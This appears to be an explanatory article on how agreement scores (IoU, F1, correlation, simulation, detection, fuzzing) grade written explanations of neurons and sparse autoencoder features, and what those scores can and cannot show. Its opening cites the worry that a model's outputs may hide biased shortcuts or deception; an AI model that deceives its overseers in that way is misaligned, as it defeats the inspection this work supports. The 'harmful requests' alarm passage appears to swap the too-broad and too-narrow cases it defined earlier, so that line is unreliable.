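# What agreement scores can and cannot certify about interpretability explanations

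## What is scored when an explanation of a neuron or feature is graded?

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation, and a neuron with a high activation counts as active on that input. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, and they often ask what makes a given neuron active. They write the answer as a short text, such as "years in the 1980s", called an explanation or a label. They then grade the text with an agreement score, which is high when the neuron is active on the inputs the label describes and inactive on the rest.

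People want such labels partly for safety. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* points out that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, so researchers look inside the model. But a large model has too many parts for anyone to inspect one by one, so the score has to stand in for a careful human reader. How well it can do that depends on how researchers compute it.

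### Units, neurons and features

People label other parts of a network as well as neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that outputs a single number for a given input, such as a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. This excludes larger components such as attention heads, which move information between words in a language model, because they do not output a single number.

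Many neurons are hard to describe with a short label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

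A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. Its encoder turns the activity at one layer, a list of numbers x, into a much longer list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, none of them below zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

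Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learns in training, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activity and the total amount of feature activation. The penalty on activation pushes most features to zero on any given input, and researchers hope that each of the few that stay active corresponds to one thing. Training does not refer to human concepts, so the labels added afterwards may not fit the features.

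In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled one of the roughly 34 million features in the largest SAE "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature's strongest activations fall almost entirely on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also fall on similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both observations can be true, because whether the label is right depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Every grading method needs some way to decide that.

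### Two lists and one number

Suppose somebody grades the label "Golden Gate Bridge" on five short texts, with invented activations:

| Subject of the text | Activation of the unit | Golden Gate Bridge present? |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge at sunset | 9 | 1 |
| Traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge | 7 | 1 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | 2 | 0 |
| A recipe for soup | 0 | 0 |
| A football result | 0 | 0 |

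The same feature, label and texts can get different scores depending on the measure and the cut-off. If any activation above zero counts as active, the unit is active and the concept is present in two texts, and at least one of the two is true in three texts, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 2/3, or 0.67. If only activations above 5 count, the IoU is 1. The correlation between the two columns, which needs no cut-off, is 0.97.

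Nearly every published grading method works this way. The inputs on which a researcher compares the unit with the concept are called the probing set, and the five texts are a very small one. The researcher lists the unit's activations on those inputs and the presence of the concept in each, then uses a formula to reduce the two lists to a single number. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier studies into this scheme, some on images and some on text, including several that look unrelated at first. The scheme doesn't cover methods that label a unit by its effect on the network's output.

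Anyone who grades a label this way chooses a metric, a source of concept labels, a granularity and a probing set. The metric is the formula that turns the two lists into a number. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, which differ considerably in the mistakes they can catch. The concept labels can come from a dataset that people have already annotated, from human raters, from a language model that judges each input, or from a generator that produces new inputs on request, in which case the request serves as the label. Granularity is the size of the thing that gets a label, such as a pixel, a token, or a whole image or text. The probing set should not overlap with the inputs used to write the explanation.

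These choices can be easy to miss when a check seems like common sense. Perhaps the most common check is to show human raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This fills in the concept list only for inputs where the unit is active, so it doesn't measure how often the concept appears when the unit is inactive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that the design and analysis of such human studies have received relatively little attention, even though researchers rely heavily on them.

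### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the first large automatic pipeline, measured how closely the units of image classifiers correspond to concepts that people have words for. The team merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most of these labels, annotators had marked the exact pixels where the concept appears.

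The units in their study are the channels of convolutional networks. A channel applies one filter at every position of the image, which produces a coarse map of where the filter responded. The procedure collects these maps for every Broden image and finds, for each unit, the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. It then enlarges each map to the size of the annotations and counts the unit as active on the pixels above that level. The procedure scores the unit against every concept by the IoU of the active pixels and the concept's annotated pixels. This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with each count first summed over the images that carry labels of the relevant category. The unit receives the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

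That cut-off looks very low. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticizes the paper for not explaining it and adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3. If the unit's region and the concept's region are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share less than 8% of their pixels. But two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025, so 0.04 is about sixteen times what chance would produce. It is decent evidence that the unit and the concept are associated, but poor evidence that "airplane" is a good description of what the unit does. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that other values change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is a fair defense for comparing networks, which was their aim, but it doesn't help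 a reader who wants to rely on the label of one particular unit.

Network Dissection also compared its automatic labels with human judgments. For a network trained to recognise places, raters saw the 15 image patches on which a unit was most active and said whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Much of that gap comes from the vocabulary, since Broden has few words for the simple patterns to which early layers respond, and a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden cannot score well. Sometimes the human and automatic labels differed. For example, human annotators called one unit a window detector, while the procedure labelled it "chequered".

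### One model explains, another simulates

Text has no easily obtained equivalent of annotated pixels, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to supply both the explanations and the concept labels. GPT-4 explained neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by the standards of the time.

For each neuron, the pipeline runs a large collection of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and records the neuron's activation on every token. It then shows GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation. Sources differ on how many excerpts are used. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who worked with the original code, report 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five shown to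 GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

To grade the explanation, a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives it along with some excerpts that were not used to write it, but not the neuron's activity on them. For every token, the simulator predicts how active a neuron matching the explanation would be. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In the two-list scheme, the simulator's predictions take the place of the concept labels, so a poor simulator can lower a good explanation's score. The choice of scoring excerpts also has large consequences. They are usually a mix of the most strongly activating texts and random ones, because a purely random sample would contain very few activations.

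The same team also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones. It measures how much the model's next-token predictions shift, compared with the shift when the neuron is fixed at its average value. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team considered this the gold standard, but it took a lot of compute and correlation seemed a reasonable proxy, so correlation became the usual score.

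In 2023, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored poorly. Of the model's 307,200 neurons of the type OpenAI labelled, just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger subject models, but they rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. The low scores therefore reflect one pipeline built with 2023 models and are little guide to what a stronger explainer can do.

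Lee and colleagues showed that scores depend partly on the pipeline that produces the explanation. They kept the neurons the same and changed only the prompt that asks for an explanation, replacing a long list of tokens and numbers with the plain text and a list of the highly active tokens. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Human ratings of the explanations for a set of better-explained neurons rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. With GPT-4 as explainer, the simulation scores no longer differed significantly between prompts.

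### Detection and fuzzing

A single SAE can have millions of features to label, which made the compute needed for simulation a serious problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed tests that need less compute. These tests rely on the observation that an SAE feature is at zero nearly all the time, so most of the prediction task is determining whether it is active at all. An explanation can thus serve as a classifier that separates activating texts from the others.

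In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and then five short texts in random order. For each text, it answers 1 if the explanation applies and 0 if not. In one worked example from the prompt, the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The right answer is 1 for a caption about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model does not have to identify which token activates the feature, so detection is more forgiving than simulation.

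Fuzzing tests whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. The texts now have marks around certain words, and the model has to judge whether the explanation covers those words. With the same football explanation, a mark around "tight end" is correct and a mark around "about" is not. An explanation that names the right words but is vague about their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is a reason to use both.

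For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 texts on which the feature was inactive. Since half the correct answers are 1 and half are 0, guessing scores about 0.5. Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, while real explanations had a median of about 0.75. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features was $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that processes a text token by token.

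(An older measure has a confusingly similar name. The "Detection Accuracy" of Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, is the share of images containing a concept in which the unit's active region overlaps it. No language model takes part.)

Set side by side, the four procedures differ in all of the choices described earlier:

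| Procedure | Metric | Source of concept labels | Granularity | Probing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | IoU | Human annotation | Pixel | Broden images |
| Simulation | Correlation | Activations predicted by a language model | Token | Top-activating and random excerpts |
| Detection | Share of correct answers | Yes-or-no judgements by a language model | Whole excerpt | Activating and inactive excerpts |
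| Fuzzing | Share of correct answers | Yes-or-no judgements by a language model | Marked tokens | Excerpts with right or wrong tokens marked |

A score applies to one particular explanation, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the feature is 90% understood. Two cases from Paulo and colleagues illustrate this. Their explainer wrote two labels for a feature that responds to the word "buffer" and its relatives. The label based on only the strongest activations described buffers as things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The label based on activations of all strengths also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples instead gave the better label, which was sensible and scored 0.89 on both tests. The mixed sample gave a vague label about prepositions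 and articles that scored barely above chance. A low score can therefore mean either that no short text describes the unit or that the explainer wrote the wrong text.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability, and they have terms for the ways a number can fail to mean what people think it means. A bathroom scale is enough to explain these terms.

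Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when arbitrary conditions change. Someone who steps off a scale and back on, or moves it to another tile, should get the same reading. A scale that always reads three kilograms too high still passes this test. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports how people interpret the reading. It depends on the use as well as the instrument, since a reading that is good evidence of someone's weight may be poor evidence of their health.

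Two kinds of evidence for validity matter especially for agreement scores. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same property, as when a bathroom scale and the balance at a doctor's surgery rank people in the same order. Agreement between two scales from the same factory would be weaker evidence, because they may share a fault. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not respond to properties it is not meant to measure. A bathroom scale fails this test if its reading rises whenever the room is warm.

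The concepts of reliability and validity also apply to agreement scores. An agreement score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when a researcher draws different texts or uses a different language model to do the scoring. If detection and simulation tend to favour the same explanations, that is convergent evidence, though slightly weaker because a language model is the judge in both. A score that rises merely because a unit is active more often has a discriminant validity problem.

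### Three things a score might support

The validity of an agreement score depends on the claim it is used to support, and people use these scores to support at least three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the label fits the inputs examined, meaning that the unit's activation and the concept tend to occur together on them. Network Dissection's IoU supports little beyond this claim, because the procedure picks the label and reports its score on the same images.

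A stronger claim is that the label predicts activity on new inputs. Simulation on excerpts that the explainer never saw is evidence for this claim, but only for similar inputs. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, since the explanations only describe a correlation. This limit is a concern for safety because the situations that people worry about most may not resemble ordinary text.

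The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept, so that changing the unit's activity would change what the model does in the way the label suggests. Several authors have independently distinguished this from the claim that the unit's activity tracks the concept. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tests by observation whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that mention a concept, and separately tests by intervention whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Templeton and colleagues also treat a feature's specificity and its influence on behaviour as separate claims to establish.

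Comparing two lists involves no intervention, so a high score does not establish this last claim. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal to later layers that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate and get the same score in either case.

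## Which wrong explanations can each score detect?

An explanation can be wrong by being too broad or too narrow. It is too broad if it covers inputs on which the unit stays inactive, as "animals" does for a neuron that is active only on dogs. It is too narrow if it leaves out inputs on which the unit is active, as "black cat" does for a neuron that is active on all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues think that most real failures come close to one of these two. For example, the label "cats" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and "birds" is too broad for one that responds only to flying birds. Several popular scores detect only one of the two mistakes because of how they are calculated.

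### The formulas

The scores are easiest to compare if the label counts as a prediction that the unit is active wherever the concept is present. Every input in the probing set then falls into one of four groups:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Unit inactive | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Too broad a label produces false positives, where the label predicts activity that never comes. Too narrow a label produces false negatives, where the unit is active and the label gave no reason to expect it. Five common scores are simple ratios of these counts:

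| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of activating inputs that contain the concept |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, high only if both are high |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | Inputs with both, divided by inputs with at least one |
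| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all inputs on which the prediction is right |

Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept. This swaps precision and recall, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses. F1, IoU and accuracy are the same under both.

These ratios need a yes or no for both the unit and the concept. Other scores can use graded values. Let aᵢ be the unit's activation on input i, and let cᵢ be how strongly the concept is present there, such as the share of raters who see it. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, takes every possible pair of one active and one inactive input. It is the share of pairs in which the active input has the higher c, with a tie worth half:

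AUC = (pairs in which the active input has the higher c + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, lowers the cut-off for c step by step from the strictest value to the most lenient. Each step k has a precision Pₖ and a recall Rₖ, and the score weights the precision by the gain in recall:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

AUC and AUPRC still need a cut-off for the unit's activity. Pearson correlation needs no cut-off at all, because it compares how far a and c lie from their own averages, ā and c̄:

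r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (cᵢ − c̄)² )

Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the averages.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues start from a probing set of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three only, so the right label is "pet". They work out precision, recall and IoU for four labels, and F1 and accuracy follow from the same counts:

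| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron does show an animal. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision because every dog and every cat activates it. Only "pet" gets full marks on the other three scores. (Correlation is 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It has no value for "animal", since a concept that is present in every picture doesn't vary.)

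The example also shows the weakness of asking human raters only about a unit's strongest activations. This check measures only recall, so an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" or even "photographed object", would pass.

### Deleting half the labels, then doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to see whether this happens beyond a toy case. Both start from a list of 1s and 0s marking where a unit's correct concept is present. The missing-labels test turns each 1 into a 0 with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test turns randomly chosen 0s into 1s until the number of 1s has about doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound metric's score should fall in both tests.

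Even a small drop in score counted in the tests, as long as it was larger than 0.001 with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in each of the two tests. The team ran the tests on simulated units that match their concept perfectly and on more than 5,000 real units in eight settings. The real units included final-layer and hidden neurons of image classifiers, units trained to recognise attributes of birds, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models for 500 common tokens.

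Of the 18 metrics, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. Two gave inconclusive results and the other eleven failed. These are the averages for real units:

| Metric | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
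| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall scores zero on the second test because extra labels can never lower it. Precision fails the first test because random deletion removes true and false positives in the same proportion on average, so precision rises by chance about as often as it falls. Accuracy does badly on both tests because activations and the concept are rare, so easy inputs with neither dominate the score, and this rarity also causes most of the other failures.

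The last row matters most for language models, because simulation scores usually come from a mix of top-activating and random texts. Correlation is one of the best metrics in the table, but with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, the share of units on which it detects the extra labels drops from 99.9% to 60.3%. If a bad label adds false positives on one input in a thousand, 25 random inputs will include none of them about 97% of the time. The top-activating half of the sample has none either, because the unit is active on those inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found explanations with very high simulation scores and fairly low F1. Anthropic's two SAE papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same kind of sampling with Spearman correlation, which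 compares ranks instead of raw values. That combination did no better, at 80.0% and 59.8%.

Detection scoring probably has the same weakness, although Oikarinen and colleagues did not test it directly. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and TN / (TN + FP), the share of inactive inputs that the label correctly rules out. If half of the texts in a detection test activate the feature and half are random texts that do not, the share of correct answers estimates balanced accuracy. A label that covers all the activating texts and 1% of all other texts would score 99.5%, even if its false positives far outnumbered its true positives across all texts.

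Oversampling the active inputs is harmless if the formula corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to use human ratings to calculate the correlation over a whole image dataset, which would cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. They oversampled the images likely to affect the correlation most and reduced the weight of each rating in proportion, so an image with twenty times its normal chance of selection counted one twentieth as much. This took about one thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

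The averages in the table also hide weaker results in individual settings for some of the metrics that passed. On the final layer of a network that classifies places, F1 and IoU fell for only 56.8% of neurons after half the labels were deleted. The activity cut-off may be the cause. If 100 images contain the concept but the cut-off is so strict that the neuron counts as active on only five of them, IoU is 0.05. If 50 labels survive the deletion and three of them belong to the five active images, IoU rises to 3/52, or 0.058. If only two do, it falls to 2/53, or 0.038. IoU is therefore about as likely to rise as to fall. AUPRC fell for 84.4% of neurons in the same setting, so if the rule had required 90% in each of the eight settings, only correlation and cosine similarity would have passed.

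The way labels were chosen for hidden neurons is another reason to trust correlation a little more than IoU here. Nobody knows the right labels for these neurons, so the team treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. Damaging a label chosen for its high IoU is very likely to lower its IoU, so the near-perfect results for F1 and IoU on hidden neurons are weaker evidence than they look.

### Real categories instead of random ones

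An obvious objection is that nobody writes an explanation by deleting or adding labels at random. Real explanations go wrong in ways that have some meaning. For example, someone who calls a beagle neuron a "dog" neuron adds other dogs, which resemble beagles far more than a random picture does.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For the extra-labels test, they replaced each class with the smallest broader category that contains it. For the missing-labels test, they replaced a broad category with its largest subcategory. They describe the results as essentially identical to those from random changes.

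The same metrics passed with real broader categories as with random additions, but the numbers differed. Correlation, F1 and IoU still fell for more than 99% of neurons when the label became too broad, and recall still never fell. But the share of neurons whose score fell rose from 0% to 64.5% for balanced accuracy, from 17.5% to 52.1% for AUC, and from 47.5% to 70.1% for correlation with top-and-random sampling. Size may explain part of this, because a real broader category can be more than twice as large as the class inside it. In a separate check on the same classifier, tripling the labels at random instead of doubling them raised the share for balanced accuracy from 24.0% to 63.6%.

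The random version of the test can exaggerate how often a weak metric misses a broad label. Even so, those metrics are a poor guide to any one neuron, since their scores fail to drop for 30% to 48% of the neurons with too broad a label. In the missing-labels test, F1 and IoU did slightly worse with real subcategories, falling for about 92% of neurons instead of 97%.

### Neurons whose function is known

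The two tests show whether a score changes in the right direction when someone damages a good label, but not whether the good label would score higher than other candidates. To test that, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known in advance. Each neuron in the last layer of a classifier stands for one class, and each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 stands for one possible next token.

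They paired every neuron with every candidate label, more than a million pairs across all the models, and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher. A metric gets 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect pair, and close to 0 if its ranking is random. Over ten set-ups, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Continuous scores did somewhat better than those that need a cut-off, probably because a single cut-off rarely suits every neuron in a layer.

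Precision scored 0.80, almost level with F1, even though it fails the missing-labels test. The ranking depends heavily on which wrong labels are available. On one ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes as candidate labels, recall scored a near-perfect 0.999. After the team added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell from 1.000 to 0.940 and F1 from 0.999 to 0.876. Anyone who validates a recall-like score on a list of narrow, mutually exclusive labels will find nothing wrong with it. Free-text explanations aren't limited to such a list, so a language model can always write a vaguer one.

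Final-layer neurons may also be easier to explain than hidden neurons or SAE features, or simply different. Training ties each final-layer neuron to a named concept, but nothing does this for the other two. For that reason, the paper advises against relying too strongly on this comparison.

### F1 and IoU are the same ranking

F1 and IoU share a row in the known-neuron study because they can never disagree about which of two labels is better. Write E for the total number of errors, FP + FN. Then IoU is TP / (TP + E) and F1 is 2TP / (2TP + E). Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + E gives

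F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises. An IoU of 0.5 always means an F1 of 0.67, so reporting both adds no information.

The equation holds only if both scores come from the same counts. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a paper on metrics for outlining objects in images, points out that it can fail when researchers compute a score for each image and then average. Suppose one label has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images, and another has 1.0 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The second label has the higher average IoU (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.59). Network Dissection avoids this by adding up the pixels over all images before dividing.

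### One score for two different mistakes

Passing both tests means that IoU goes down for both kinds of mistake. It doesn't mean that anyone can read off which mistake occurred. The formulas give

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

and this treats precision and recall exactly alike. Take a unit that is active on 100 inputs. One label covers 50 of them and nothing else, so it has precision 1, recall 0.5 and an IoU of 50/100. Another covers all 100 plus 100 inputs on which the unit is inactive, so it has precision 0.5, recall 1 and an IoU of 100/200. Both score 0.5. Correlation hardly separates them either if the unit is rarely active. For a unit that is active on 1% of inputs, it is about 0.70 for both labels.

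Suppose somebody uses a unit labeled "harmful requests" as an alarm. If the label is too narrow, the alarm goes off for every harmful request and just as often for something else, which is a nuisance. A label that is too broad could be dangerous, because the alarm would miss half of all harmful requests and people would take its silence as reassurance.

Even features with excellent scores can have labels of the second sort. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features of a very large SAE trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor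 imitation by the language model does not explain these failures. Human judges found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Only about 6% of the well-scored features had this problem, but the study left out rare features and those that need a long context, and it used no written labels. Rewording the label may not help for some of the affected features, because they respond to an apparently arbitrary part of what people would call one concept.

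In other cases the label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Every activating text contains a third-person singular verb, so the label's recall would be perfect.

False positives add up when many explanations are used at once. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an attempt to replace the real activations in one component of a language model with activations predicted from written explanations. The predictions were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the features without hurting the model. A statistical correction helped, but the result was still no better than setting the whole component's output to zero. The main cause was that the explanations were not specific enough,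 so they predicted activity where the features were inactive.

Tests on newly written text are good at catching explanations that are too broad, but they favour ones that are too narrow. They usually count only the texts written for the label as containing the concept, and treat an ordinary dataset as negative examples even though some of it contains the concept too. Those examples are in effect missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such evaluations therefore tend to use metrics that ignore missing labels, which produces the bias towards narrow explanations. They suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into F1.

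Reporting precision and recall separately is more informative still. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) do this for image models in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They report pixel-level versions of both alongside IoU because they consider each metric flawed on its own. Makinwa and colleagues had earlier compared labels that name one concept with labels that join three, such as "baseball field OR tennis court OR pitch". The longer label had a higher IoU for 99.8% of the 512 units in one network, but a higher score on their detection accuracy, which works like precision but counts whole images, for only 43%. Adding an "OR" never reduces the number of activations a label covers, but the unit is inactive on some of the images it adds.

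### Why passing both tests is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, and cosine similarity is a good example. It passes both tests and comes second in the known-neuron study. But when they added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute neurons, its result in that study fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for every other metric stayed the same. The constant shift is meaningless because the next layer can cancel it out, but it made cosine similarity favour very general concepts that are present almost all the time. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts the averages first.

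The tests also used correct concept labels throughout, so they don't measure the errors a language model makes when it judges whether a text fits an explanation. They only check whether a label covers the right inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that existing validation methods don't test whether an explanation can distinguish high activation from low. Any score built from the four counts has this problem, because it treats an activation just above the cut-off the same as the strongest one in the dataset. Suppose someone claims that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds strongly to other bridges and only weakly to the Golden Gate, when the reverse is true. If any activation above zero counts as active, this claim gets the same F1 and IoU as the correct one. Correlation would detect the error, as long as the predictions are graded.

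None of the scores in this section can detect when several units share the same explanation, because each score compares one explanation with one unit. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that many SAE features can share an explanation, and proved that detection-style scores do not change when this happens. McCann estimates that the average explanation supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature, and proposes an additional score that penalises explanations that fail to distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

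## How does the rarity of a concept change what a score means?

An agreement score depends on how well a label fits a unit, how often the unit is active, and how often the concept occurs. Readers who ignore these frequencies, which psychologists call base rates, can judge a label too harshly or too generously. A label that fits most of a unit's activity can have a very low IoU, and a label that is wrong nearly every time it predicts activity can have a detection score near 1.

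### The floor and the ceiling of IoU

Let p be the share of inputs on which a unit is active and q the share that contain the concept. If the two have nothing to do with each other, they occur together on a share pq of the inputs. At least one of them occurs on p + q − pq, because adding p and q counts the overlap twice. Over a large dataset, the IoU to expect by chance is therefore

chance IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

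There is also a highest possible value. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two sets. When it is that large, the bigger set contains the smaller one, and the union is simply the bigger set:

highest IoU = min(p, q) / max(p, q)

An IoU of 1 is possible only if the unit and the concept are equally common.

Network Dissection fixes p at about 0.5%, but q differs from concept to concept. To see what the cut-off of 0.04 demands, write x for the share of pixels where unit and concept coincide. Then IoU = x / (p + q − x), which gives

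x = IoU × (p + q) / (1 + IoU)

Dividing x by p gives the share of the unit's active pixels that show the concept, which is the label's recall.

| Concept covers | Chance IoU | Highest IoU | Active pixels that show the concept at an IoU of 0.04 | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | 0.0025 | 1 | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 11.5% | 12 times |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% | 8 times |
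| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% | 8 times |
| 15% | 0.0049 | 0.03 | Out of reach | |

A unit can pass the same cut-off with 81% or 7.7% of its active pixels on the concept. No unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels, even if all of the unit's active pixels show the concept.

Broden contains both ends of this range. Bau and colleagues gave every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and a unit needs about 74% of its active pixels in that colour to count as a detector. Broden also has 468 scene labels, which apply to whole images. If each image with a scene label has only one, the average scene covers about 0.2% of the pixels in those images, and a unit needs 5.5% of its active pixels in that scene to count as a detector.

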